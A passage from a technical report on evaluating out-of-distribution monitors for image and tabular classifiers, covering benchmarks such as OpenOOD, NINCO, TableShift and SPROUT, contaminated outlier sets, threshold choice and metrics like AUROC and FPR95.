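The monitors also made the system perform worse on clean images. The classifier alone had an MCC of 0.96 on clean GTSRB. Adding Outside-the-Box lowered the system's MCC to 0.64, ALOOC lowered it to 0.51, and ODIN lowered it to 0.50. On CIFAR-10, the MCC fell from 0.74 to between 0.53 and 0.64.

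### Were the monitors really no better than random?

An MCC near 0 means that a monitor's alarms were useless at one threshold, but the score behind them may still be good. The two bell curves from earlier, centred on 0 for harmless inputs and on 2 for bad ones, give an AUROC of 0.92. With equal numbers of harmless and bad inputs, a threshold of 1 gives an MCC of 0.68. With the same scores, a threshold so low that 99% of harmless inputs trigger an alarm gives an MCC of 0.07.

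The thresholds in the 2021 benchmark had this problem. For ALOOC, Ferreira and colleagues set each class's threshold at its average reconstruction error in training. Unless the errors are heavily skewed, about half of all ordinary images lie above the average, so this threshold produces a false-alarm rate near 50%. The measured rates on the three datasets with new classes were 50%, 63% and 56%.

ODIN's thresholds were stranger, at 0.0237 with 43 classes and 0.1007 with 10. At a temperature of 1,000, softmax makes all classes look almost equally likely, so every confidence lies just above 1/43 (0.0233) in the first case and just above 0.1 in the second. This is not an error, since only the order of the scores matters, but the thresholds must be rounded carefully. A confidence of 0.0237 means that the top logit leads the other 42 by about 19 on average, and lowering the threshold by 0.0001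 reduces the required lead to about 15.

But rounding can't explain everything. Ferreira and colleagues describe ODIN's threshold as the lowest confidence it produced on the training data. Hardly any clean test images should score below that, yet in the test with Belgian signs, ODIN flagged 99% of the clean German ones. Either the threshold was not set as described, or the monitor handled test images differently from training images.

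The precision column also doesn't match the makeup of the sets, which were supposed to consist mostly of transformed images. If a monitor flags every image, its precision equals the share of threat images in the set. Outside-the-Box flagged every image in the snowy CIFAR-10 set and got a precision of 0.14, which would mean that only 14% of the images were snowy. But with all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images transformed and 10,000 clean ones added, the set is 86% snowy and 14% clean. The same calculation for GTSRB gives a clean share of 20%, and the table shows a precision of 0.20 for monitors that flagged both groups about equally often.

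The evaluation of these sets seems to have counted clean images as the threat. That would also explain why, in the published tables for transformed and attacked images, ODIN's recall is always 0.19 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on GTSRB, while its false-alarm rate varies. The recall should vary and the false-alarm rate should stay constant, because only the threats change between sets.

If the labels were swapped, every affected MCC has the wrong sign. Correcting the sign barely changes values near 0, but it turns ALOOC's 0.81 on snowy signs into −0.81. A swap wouldn't explain all the oddities. On rotated images, ALOOC has no false alarms, a recall of 0.71 on CIFAR-10 and an MCC of exactly 0, which is impossible if the set contained any clean images. On the set that mixes German signs with CIFAR-10 photographs, ODIN's precision implies that about 17% of the images were unfamiliar, while the figures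 for the other two monitors imply about 80%.

The system scores are somewhat more convincing as a warning that a monitor can make a system worse. On clean images the classifier is nearly always right, so nearly every alarm discards a correct answer, and monitors with thresholds like these will harm any system. It is still hard to see how a system with ODIN could score 0.50 on clean GTSRB if ODIN discarded almost every answer. The test also left out the conditions in which a monitor could help, so it can't show whether the gain in safety would have justified the loss of availability.

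The remaining finding covers three monitors on one small network, with thresholds that were not tuned on threats. Ferreira and colleagues chose this because they considered it unrealistic to calibrate ODIN on unfamiliar images, as its inventors had done, and they acknowledge that the choice made the results drastically worse. Later tests don't support the stronger reading. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested ODIN on a larger CIFAR-10 network and measured an AUROC of 0.83 on unfamiliar images that resemble CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on images that don't. Both scores are well short of reliable but far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

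### Time and memory

A benchmark should also measure how long the monitor takes to run. Ferreira and colleagues timed the processing of single images on a laptop-class processor and found that the monitor took about 96% of the total time in all three cases.

| Monitor | Classifying (seconds) | Monitoring (seconds) | Monitor's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOOC | 0.0070 | 0.2217 | 98.9 MB |
| Outside-the-Box | 0.0021 | 0.0529 | 6.4 MB |
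| ODIN | 0.0007 | 0.0246 | 1.5 MB |

The 96% is due in large part to the tiny classifier. ODIN needs two forward passes and one backward pass, so it should take a few times as long as classification. Here it took 35 times as long, and most of that time was probably software overhead. ALOOC's memory use is a more lasting problem, because it needs a separate 2.3 MB network for each of the 43 classes.

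On ResNet-50, a much larger network, Zhang and colleagues found that softmax confidence, the largest logit and ReAct added almost nothing to the running time, while some other methods increased it by orders of magnitude. Monitors that compare an image with its nearest neighbours in the training data also have to store that data in some form. Storing 2,048 activations for each of 1.2 million training images, at four bytes per activation, takes almost 10 GB.

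### Tuning on one set of outliers and testing on another

Tuning a monitor on the same threat that it will face in the test is too easy, and tuning it on clean images alone can produce thresholds like ODIN's. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a way between the two, which they call OD-test. It uses three datasets:

1. Fit the monitor on training images of the known classes.
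2. Choose the threshold, and any other settings, that best separate held-back familiar images from a first set of outliers.
3. Measure accuracy on new familiar images and a second, different set of outliers.
4. Repeat this with every combination of datasets and average the results.

For the road-sign reader, this could mean choosing the threshold with Belgian signs and testing the monitor on photographs of shop logos. The test set represents inputs the engineers couldn't imagine, unlike those in the tuning set.

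Shafaei and colleagues trained an ordinary network to tell familiar images from one set of outliers. It was almost perfect at that task, but its accuracy fell to 68% on a second set, where guessing would give 50%. They also ran each method on 308 combinations of three datasets and compared the results with 46 ordinary tests on two datasets. Methods with more adjustable parts lost the most accuracy on the three-dataset tests. ODIN did best on larger images, though its average accuracy stayed below 80%.

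These were 2018 methods, but results still depend on the tuning set. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports that results can vary widely with the choice of tuning outliers, especially for detectors with many parameters, and that this also happens with the tuning sets in existing benchmarks.

### What OpenOOD standardised

For years, nearly every paper tested its monitor on its own selection of datasets. Zhang and colleagues charted more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern in the datasets used. Their benchmark, OpenOOD, specifies the familiar images, the outliers for tuning and the outliers for testing. It divides the test outliers into "near" ones, which are hard to distinguish from the known classes, and "far" ones, which are easier.

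| Known classes | Near outliers | Far outliers | Outliers for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 other classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Held-out part of OpenImage-O |

The tuning and test outliers share no classes, but they can come from the same collection, so the separation is weaker than in OD-test when its two sets come from different sources. Zhang and colleagues also left out two popular sets because the images contained visible resizing artifacts, which a monitor can detect without recognizing what the images show.

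They tested about 40 methods and found no overall winner. These are some of the AUROC values, in percent:

| Monitor | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
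| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH, which removes and rescales activations before it computes an energy score, was the best of these monitors on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, so an engineer who chose a monitor from the CIFAR-10 results alone would have rejected it.

OpenOOD also has a "full-spectrum" test, in which blurred, corrupted or restyled images of known classes count as familiar. Most monitors lost more than 10 points of AUROC on near outliers in this test, because they flagged the altered images. Ferreira and colleagues count an alarm on a foggy image of a car as a correct detection, whereas the full-spectrum test counts it as a false alarm. Results from the two benchmarks can be compared only after correcting for this difference.

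### Outlier sets that contain known classes

Many standard outlier sets are full of objects from the classes they are supposed to exclude. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each set commonly used with ImageNet-1K for objects from its 1,000 classes.

| Outlier set | Images that show a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
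| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the classes overlap. For example, Places has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet has a class "hay". In other cases a known object appears by accident, such as an airplane in a picture of the sky.

Outlier images that also contain ImageNet objects penalize better classifiers. One photograph shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. A strong network confidently recognized the oranges, so the benchmark recorded a miss. A weaker network classified the animal as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, and the benchmark counted this as a detected outlier. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such images from Places, the miss rate fell by 19.6 points for softmax confidence and 26.3 points for the Mahalanobis distance, so the contamination had also hidden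 part of the difference between the two monitors.

A very low miss rate on a contaminated set is therefore suspicious. A perfect monitor would let about 60% of the Places images pass. In more recent tests by Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (*Fi-ImageNet-1k*, 2026), the best of 21 monitors let only 25% pass. If the estimate from the 400 images is right, that monitor wrongly rejected images of known classes that made up at least a third of the set.

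Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. OpenOOD adopted NINCO, but its other "near" set for ImageNet is SSB-hard, so half of the "near" average comes from a set in which about two in five images show a known class. *COSTARR* (2025) leaves sets with more than 20% contamination out of its main results, while *Vision Also You Need* (2026) still uses Places and Textures.

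Balachandran's mistake with the memos appears to be rarer. Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of datasets for signs that a supposedly new class had been in the monitor's fitting data. Only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as outliers triggered the check, and it did so because that pair is hard rather than because the fitting data included the outliers.

### The newest image benchmarks

Photographing everything from scratch is one way to avoid contamination. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) dropped grains, nuts, glass, stones and other small objects through an industrial sorting machine and took 3.1 million pictures in 444 classes. They ran one class at a time, cleaned the machine in between, and photographed each object only once. The known classes are kinds of food. The outliers come in four grades: other foods, non-food objects, unrelated photographs, and synthetic images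 that imitate camera failures and corrupted data.

Krumpl and colleagues argue that the usual threshold, which lets 95% of familiar images pass, is too loose for industry, since few plants can afford to throw away 5% of good products. They also report results at 99%. A small benchmark can't support that figure, because only 1 in 100 familiar images determines where the threshold lies. These are the shares of outliers that two of their 22 monitors missed:

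| Outliers | Gram, 95% pass | Gram, 99% pass | Softmax, 95% pass | Softmax, 99% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other foods | 35.7% | 54.6% | 68.8% | 87.8% |
| Non-food objects | 19.8% | 36.9% | 60.7% | 82.5% |
| Unrelated photographs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 57.2% | 75.8% |
| Camera failures and other synthetic images | 0.4% | 2.4% | 62.4% | 79.7% |

Gram, which checks how activations vary together in many layers of the network, was the best monitor here. In OpenOOD it was among the worst, with an AUROC of 59% on near outliers for CIFAR-10. The sorting machine's plain blue background and even light probably make the activations more regular, which helps methods like Gram. This result is therefore a better guide than the OpenOOD ranking for a plant with a similar camera, but not for a car maker.

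The classifier's training method also affects how well monitors work. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), by the same three researchers, tested 21 monitors on each of 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. More accurate classifiers tended to be easier to monitor, up to the standard version's accuracy of about 76%. Above that, the relation was weakly negative. Some training methods that raise accuracy also push the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images closer together. A benchmark result for a standard network may therefore not apply to the same network trained with a newer method, so engineers should repeat the test on the classifier they will use.

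Large pretrained models have improved the best scores. A vision-language model learns from pictures with text and can compare an image with the name of a class, so it needs no training on the classes. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 85.8% for near outliers and 97.7% for far ones on OpenOOD's ImageNet test. The best older methods in its comparison reached 82.6% and 96.5%. At a threshold that passes 95% of familiar images, the new method still missed 53% of the near outliers, though some of these will be SSB-hard images that show known objects. *OODBench* (2026) tests how well vision-language models themselves handle unusual images and doesn't evaluate monitors.

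The hardest current test is built from labelling errors in ImageNet. Rozumnyi and colleagues started with 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each image using an AI-written description and a reverse image search, and a third joined them when they disagreed. The researchers kept 655 images that clearly show something outside the 1,000 classes. Each had once been mistaken for a known class, so the set consists of close lookalikes, and a monitor's miss rate on it doesn't predict how often the monitor would fail in ordinary use.

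On a strong classifier, EVA02-L, the best monitor missed 65% of these images, compared with 17% on NINCO. With 655 images, the margin of error is just under 4 points either way, much too small to explain the gap. The lowest miss rate with any conventional classifier was 64%, from a network with 6.7 billion parameters.

Vision-language models did better when they had names for the unknown things. Rozumnyi and colleagues used a language model to list 20 close relatives of each known class, about 19,600 names, and treated an image as suspicious if it matched those names better than the known ones. The best model, SigLIP2, then missed 51%. Given the correct names of the 522 unknown classes in the test, it missed only 6%. The model could already distinguish the lookalikes from the known classes, and mainly lacked the right names to compare them with. Nobody has a complete list for an open road,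 but staff at a sorting plant could list many of the foreign objects likely to fall onto its belt.

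## Testing monitors of tabular classifiers

Monitors are harder to test on tabular data than on images. Image alterations such as added fog don't apply to a hospital record, and even a doctor may not notice a wrong value in one. The columns also hold different kinds of data. One might contain blood pressures and another ward codes, while a third might be empty for half the patients.

Mixing numeric and categorical columns distorts distance scores. Engineers usually turn each category into a column of zeros and ones and then divide every column by its standard deviation. If a ward takes 1 patient in 100, its column has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Every patient on that ward then lies about 10 standard deviations from the average, however ordinary the rest of the record is. Missing values can have the opposite effect. If software fills each gap with the column's average before the monitor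 scores the row, the gap adds nothing to the row's distance from the average. A monitor should therefore count the gaps before the software fills them.

Many tabular systems also use a different kind of classifier, based on decision trees. A tree applies yes-or-no tests to single columns until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf, and outputs the class shares of the training rows in that leaf. A random forest averages many trees, while XGBoost and CatBoost add up small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. None of these models has activations, so the box monitor can't be used on them. A tree's output also doesn't depend on how far a value is past a threshold. If the last test on lactate is whether it exceeds 4, then values of 5 and 5,000 get the same prediction with the same confidence.

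The threats come mostly from changes over time, between places or in policy, such as when a laboratory replaces a machine, a bank starts lending in another region, or a government changes who qualifies for a benefit. Public test data represent some of these changes poorly. According to *From Zero to Hero* (2026), most public benchmarks for finding unusual rows are mainly numeric, and the few categories they contain rarely have much to do with what makes a row unusual. A good published result may therefore be a poor guide to how well a monitor works on a table full of category codes.

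### Ordinary values in an unusual combination

Suppose a children's hospital uses a classifier to choose between a small and a large dose. In its training data, the average age is 9 years with a standard deviation of 4, the average weight is 32 kg with a standard deviation of 14, and the correlation between them is 0.9. A new row gives an age of 3 and a weight of 53 kg, perhaps because someone typed in another patient's weight. The age is 1.5 standard deviations below average and the weight is 1.5 above, so each value is common on its own, but the combination is new.

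For two columns with correlation $\rho$, measured in standard deviations as $a$ and $b$, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$s = \frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

An ordinary 15-year-old who weighs 53 kg has $a = b = 1.5$ and a score of 2.4. The 3-year-old has $a = -1.5$ and $b = 1.5$, which gives a score of 45.

| Score | Age 15, 53 kg | Age 3, 53 kg | Notices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns more than 2 standard deviations out | 0 | 0 | No |
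| Confidence of one tree that asks only about weight | 99% | 99% | No |
| Confidence of a forest, half asking about weight and half about age | 99% | 50% | Yes |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 2.4 | 45 | Yes |
| Rebuilding error of an autoencoder with a one-number code | 0 | 2.25 | Yes |

The single tree puts the 3-year-old's row in a leaf full of heavy teenagers, with its usual confidence. The forest's confidence drops only because its trees use different columns and give different predictions. The autoencoder has learned that age and weight rise together, so it reconstructs the odd row as an average child.

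Distance scores can also miss a mistake when a table has many columns. With 100 other unrelated columns, ordinary rows have squared distances of about 102, with a standard deviation of 14, and the row with the mistake still stands out. With 1,000 other columns, the standard deviation is about 45, and the same mistake no longer stands out. Distance scores can also miss an unusual combination of three values if every pair is common, because a covariance matrix only records how pairs of columns vary together.

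### Choosing what to hold out

The test should imitate how people will use the classifier. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of fraud detection. An investigator who searches past transactions can test on a random sample of them, but a bank that wants to stop fraud as it happens has to test on transactions later than the training data. The paper introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 tables, each with a random, temporal or grouped split. A grouped split keeps all rows from one hospital or customer together in either the training set or the test set. For two grouped tables, the ranking of classifiers under a random split had correlations of only 0.49 and 0.60 with the ranking under the proper split, where 1 means the same order.

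| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out a later period | How the monitor copes with ordinary change over time | Which change caused an alarm, or how a future change will look |
| Hold out a hospital or region | Whether the monitor works in a new place | How places differ in general, if only one or two are held out |
| Hold out a class | Whether the monitor detects an unknown class | How it reacts to changes within the known classes |
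| Rescale or blank columns | The response to known damage at a chosen strength | How often such damage occurs, or how several columns change together |

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, provide 15 yes-or-no tasks with a held-out group in each. They tested 19 kinds of classifier and no monitors, but a tester can add a monitor to the same data. These are some of the accuracy losses for the better of XGBoost and LightGBM, a similar tree method:

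| Task | What differs in the held-out group | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Will a student answer the next question correctly? | School | 34.5 |
| Will a borrower repay a home-equity loan? | Estimated credit risk | 22.6 |
| Does a person on a low income have public health insurance? | Disability status | 14.5 |
| Will a diabetic patient return to hospital within 30 days? | Source of admission | 5.9 |
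| Does a worker earn at least $56,000? | Region | 1.3 |

In the income task, a monitor that flags every row from the new region would reject predictions that are almost as reliable as before. Across the tasks, the loss of accuracy had a correlation of about 0.7 with the change in how common each answer was. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the loss and the size of the change in the inputs. A monitor that compares only inputs may therefore react strongly to a harmless shift and weakly to one that lowers accuracy, so the test should record both the shift and the errors.

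The result of a test that holds out a class depends on which class is held out. In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) left out each class of four tables in turn and checked whether the classifier's output probabilities revealed the missing class. For random forest, XGBoost and CatBoost, the AUROC on two of the tables was between 0.50 and 0.51, which is chance level. On the other two, both tables of wines, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.57, but those figures are all multiples of 1/30, so they probably come from very few rows or a coarse calculation. The wine classes are also quality grades, and a wine from a missing middle grade resembles wines in the grades just above and below. An unseen type of network attack may be easier to recognize. Intrusion records, which researchers have also used to test the window monitor SafeML, suit this design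 because they label each attack by type.

Cheng and colleagues also removed columns and filled them with substitute values. On yes-or-no tasks, removing 20% of the columns lowered average accuracy from 84% to 77% for XGBoost and from 87% to 83% for CatBoost. Removing 60% lowered it to 58% for XGBoost and 71% for CatBoost. A simple rule can detect a missing column, so this test is useful for deciding how many columns can be missing before the rule should block the prediction.

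### Image methods lose their rank

Detectors that do well on images do not keep their ranking on tabular data. The clearest evidence comes from *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023). The researchers trained neural networks to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data on intensive-care patients in two databases, eICU (54,826 patients) and MIMIC-IV (18,180). They tested 7 detectors that model the inputs and 17 that use the trained network.

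For a far test, they used one database as familiar and the other as unfamiliar. For near tests, they divided a single database, for example by taking patients over 70 as familiar and younger ones as unfamiliar. These are AUROC values, in percent, with a tabular version of ResNet as the classifier:

| Monitor | eICU, other database | eICU, younger patients | MIMIC-IV, other database | MIMIC-IV, other care units |
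|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 96.5 | 50.0 | 99.8 | 79.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.9 | 51.6 | 99.7 | 74.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 91.2 | 50.1 | 93.0 | 57.7 |
| Softmax confidence | 63.6 | 47.1 | 19.5 | 65.0 |
| Energy | 64.4 | 46.8 | 38.5 | 66.5 |
| ASH | 68.1 | 47.2 | 40.5 | 63.9 |

The Mahalanobis distance detected patients from another database far better than softmax confidence or ASH did, although on OpenOOD's images it had done worse than softmax confidence and, on ImageNet, worse than ASH as well. When MIMIC-IV was the in-distribution data, softmax confidence performed much worse than chance because the network assigned higher confidence to patients from the other database than to those from MIMIC-IV.

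The same happened when Azizmalayeri and colleagues multiplied one column by 10, 100 or 1,000. On eICU, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose from 74% at a factor of 10 to 89% at 100 and 91% at 1,000, while that of softmax confidence fell from 49% to 35% and 17%. The usual kind of network is piecewise linear, so once a value is extreme enough, the gap between the logits grows in proportion to it and the confidence approaches 100%. The FT-Transformer was less prone to this, and its softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 74% at a factor of 100 and 66% at 1,000.

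Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested no tree models. A tree's confidence would stay constant once a corrupted feature passed the tree's last split on that feature. Further corruption wouldn't raise the confidence, but a monitor couldn't use it to detect the corruption either. The benchmark also scores monitors only on how well they detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Nearly every monitor failed to flag the younger patients as OOD, which matters only if the classifier is worse at predicting their outcomes.

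### New customers and new classes

In many systems, a monitor should not raise an alarm just because a patient or customer is new. A shop's classifier, for example, sees new sellers every day and should accept their products unless they belong to an unknown category. *CCD* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces NEO-Tab, a benchmark for such cases. It has 14 tables, and every test row comes from a period or a source, such as a person or seller, that is absent from the training data. The benchmark treats rows from known classes as harmless and rows from one held-out class as threats.

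Their main classifier was TabPFN v2, a tabular foundation model, meaning a network that has learned from a huge number of other tables, in this case artificial ones. It reads the labelled training rows together with the new row and predicts without further training. The table compares the usual random split with the stricter test, again as AUROC in percent:

| Monitor | Random split | New sources only |
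|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 67.6 | 56.6 |
| Nearest neighbours, original columns | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| Nearest neighbours, internal values of the network | 83.8 | 67.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance, internal values of the network | 85.6 | 73.6 |
| CCD | 86.5 | 81.8 |

Monitoring internal values works better than monitoring the original columns on the random split, but worse on the stricter test. On one table of gesture recordings, the network's median confidence was 0.98 for known classes from familiar sources, 0.51 for known classes from new sources, and 0.76 for the unknown class. A confidence threshold would therefore reject the harmless rows from new sources before the rows of the unknown class. In a separate comparison, new sources lowered the AUROC of softmax confidence by 8.5 to 9.2 points for three foundation models and by 5.1 points for CatBoost, a tree model.

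CCD, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, creates new sources on purpose. It removes a group of sources from the training rows, scores them with the rest, and repeats this for up to five groups. The results show how harmless rows from new sources normally score. CCD then expresses three distances and the classifier's confidence relative to those normal scores and combines them:

$$s(x) = \frac{v(x) + a\,u(x)}{1+a}$$

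Here $v$ is the combined distance, $u$ is the score computed from the classifier's confidence, and $a$ is the share of removed rows that the classifier still predicts with more than 90% confidence. The confidence gets a third of the weight if $a$ is 0.5, and no weight if $a$ is 0 because the classifier is never sure about new sources.

CCD beat a tuned nearest-neighbour monitor by 7.4 points and won on 12 of the 14 tables. It also beat the best older method, an outlier score from TabPFN itself, by 6.9 points, but that difference was not statistically significant. With a tree model, engineers could refit the classifier without each group in turn and compute the same reference scores, although Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

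Conventional neural networks are worth monitoring as well as foundation models. In BeyondArena results from *OrionMoE-v1.0* (2026), a tuned conventional network, RealMLP, had the highest rating on both grouped and temporal splits. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that its newer foundation model matches the best competitors on such splits for tables of up to 100,000 rows. These results measure prediction quality, and nobody has run a comparable range of monitors on all these classifiers.

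### SPROUT: rejecting wrong predictions

SPROUT targets wrong predictions instead of unfamiliar rows. It treats the classifier as a black box, using the training data and the classifier's predictions but no activations, so it works with tree models. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) introduced SPROUT, and *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) extended it and tested it much more widely.

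For each row, SPROUT computes nine kinds of uncertainty measure. A second classifier, the adjudicator, uses them to accept or reject the prediction. The last column shows how much each measure contributed to the adjudicator for ordinary tabular classifiers, with contributions summing to 1.

| Measure | How SPROUT computes it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Column ranges | Share of columns outside an interval around the training average | 0.032 |
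| Confidence | 1 minus the highest class probability | 0.027 |
| Entropy | How evenly the probabilities spread over the classes | 0.036 |
| Naive Bayes | Entropy of a simple model that treats columns as independent | 0.010 |
| One checker | Whether XGBoost agrees with the prediction, and how sure it is | 0.189 |
| Several checkers | The same comparison, averaged over each of three groups of classifiers | 0.394 |
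| Bagged trees | The same comparison with trees that each learned from part of the data | 0.289 |
| Neighbours | Share of the 19 nearest training rows that the classifier puts in the same class | 0.004 |
| Autoencoder | Rebuilding error | 0.017 |

Disagreement between classifiers makes up 87% of the total. In the dose example, too, the forest detected the odd row because its trees gave different predictions. The column check may contribute little because its interval is set to extend 0.9 standard deviations to each side of the average, which excludes 37% of ordinary values in a normally distributed column.

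Khokhar and colleagues used 31 tables: 11 of network intrusions, 10 of attacks on biometric logins, 7 of hardware failures and 3 from connected devices. They ran nine classifiers, including single trees, random forests, XGBoost, logistic regression and two neural networks. They trained the adjudicator, a random forest of 30 trees, on the classifiers' right and wrong predictions for 26 tables with more than 13 million rows, then tested it on the other five. They repeated this with five different splits of the tables. For a new table, engineers therefore fit the measures to their own training data but can reuse the adjudicator.

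SPROUT did best with logistic regression on SDN20, a table of network traffic. The classifier alone got 22.63% of the rows wrong. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of the predictions, including all the errors and only about 1 correct prediction per 10,000 rows. On the three test tables that the paper charts, error rates were as high as 40% without SPROUT and below 10% with it. In other cases, SPROUT rejected more correct predictions. With the neural network TabNet on the intrusion table UNSW-NB15, it rejected about as many predictions as there were errors, but many errors still got through, so many of the rejected predictions were correct.

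Khokhar and colleagues also tested two other versions:

- **Images:** the test covered six networks on CIFAR-10, Food-101, and sets of flowers and facial expressions. For AlexNet on Food-101, wrong answers that reached the user fell from 16.69% to 3.28%. SPROUT caught almost all errors on CIFAR-10 with few rejections, but brought little improvement on flowers and faces.
- **Classifiers trained without labels:** the test covered eight methods that separate normal from abnormal rows. SPROUT at least halved the errors that got through, but many remained on a table from an industrial control system.

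The SDN20 result is less impressive than it looks. SPROUT's checkers include XGBoost and random forests, which are usually more accurate than logistic regression. If a checker is nearly always right, any disagreement with it reveals an error, but engineers could then use the checker as the classifier. The result also compares SPROUT only with having no monitor. It would be fairer to compare the errors that remain with SPROUT to those that remain when a threshold on the classifier's own confidence rejects the same share of predictions.

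The tests don't show how SPROUT handles a new threat either. Khokhar and colleagues divided each table 70/30 and don't describe holding out an attack type or a later period for testing. In the only division they describe in detail, the test tables include hard-drive records from 2020, and the adjudicator's training tables include a file for 2017 to 2020 that seems to contain the same records.

SPROUT makes classification about four times slower for ordinary tabular classifiers and about five times slower for the other two versions. Engineers who need more speed could start by dropping the neighbour measure, which is among the slowest to compute and contributes almost nothing.

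## Measuring what a monitor gains and what it costs

The SPROUT results show how many errors the monitor missed and how many predictions it rejected. Many papers on monitors report neither and instead summarize performance over all possible thresholds. That helps when comparing scores, but an engineer who installs a monitor has to pick one threshold and accept the misses and false alarms that come with it.

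### Measures that need no threshold

*What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs in graph data, uses the three most common summaries.

- **AUROC**, the chance that a bad input outscores a harmless one, is also the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, which is where the name comes from.
- **AUPR** is the area under a curve of precision against recall, so it is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and the monitor catches more of the bad inputs. Random alarms give an AUROC of 0.5, but their AUPR equals the share of bad inputs in the test, for example 0.01 if 1 input in 100 is bad.
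- **FPR95** is the false-alarm rate at 95% recall. The tester lowers the threshold until the monitor catches 95% of the bad inputs and then counts how many harmless ones it flags.

FPR95 uses a threshold, but the tester finds it from the test's labelled bad inputs, which an engineer doesn't have in advance.

These measures can lead to quite different conclusions. Suppose Monitor A's scores follow the two bell curves from earlier, centred on 0 for harmless inputs and on 2 for bad ones. Monitor B scores harmless inputs the same way, but its scores for bad inputs are centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, so some bad inputs get very high scores and others score much like harmless ones.

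| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| False-alarm rate at 95% recall | 36% | 61% |
| Share of bad inputs missed when 95% of harmless ones pass | 36% | 25% |

A and B have nearly the same AUROC, but A is much better if the system must catch almost everything, and B is better if false alarms must be rare.

Papers use the name FPR95 for both of the last two rows because they differ on which inputs count as positive. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) uses it for the false-alarm rate, as this report does, while *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) uses it for the share of unfamiliar inputs missed. Monitor B's FPR95 could therefore be 61% or 25%, depending on the paper.

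### A good threshold exists, but someone has to find it

An AUROC of 1 means that at least one threshold perfectly separates the harmless inputs in the test from the bad ones. The range of such thresholds may be very narrow, as Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*. Testers also usually compute AUROC separately for each set of unfamiliar images, as if the engineer could adjust the threshold for each one, but in use one threshold has to work for every threat.

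Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared ODIN with SNGP, a network designed to preserve the distances between inputs. Both classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and each monitor had one threshold, set to give 5% false alarms.

| Unfamiliar images | Monitor | AUROC | Missed at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | ODIN | 99.1% | 4.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | SNGP | 97.4% | 14.1% |
| SVHN | ODIN | 89.9% | 50.9% |
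| SVHN | SNGP | 99.1% | 5.0% |

With a threshold fitted to SVHN, ODIN would have missed 18.5% of its house numbers and falsely flagged 18.5% of the familiar images. The threshold set from familiar images alone missed half of the house numbers. A third threshold, tuned on CIFAR-100 as a stand-in for unknown threats, gave results close to those of the fitted one, missing 17.0% of the house numbers and falsely flagging 19.6% of the familiar images.

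Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which averages the false-alarm rate and the miss rate over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Monitors that leave a wide gap between harmless and bad scores therefore do better. However, as they acknowledge, AUTC depends on the scale of the scores. If a monitor gives every harmless input a score of 0.4 and every bad one 0.6, its AUTC is 0.4, where lower is better. Stretching the scores to 0.1 and 0.9 improves the AUTC to 0.1 without changing how the inputs are ranked. In their test on Tiny ImageNet, SNGP had a better AUTC than ODIN, although it missed three times as many images at the same false-alarm rate.

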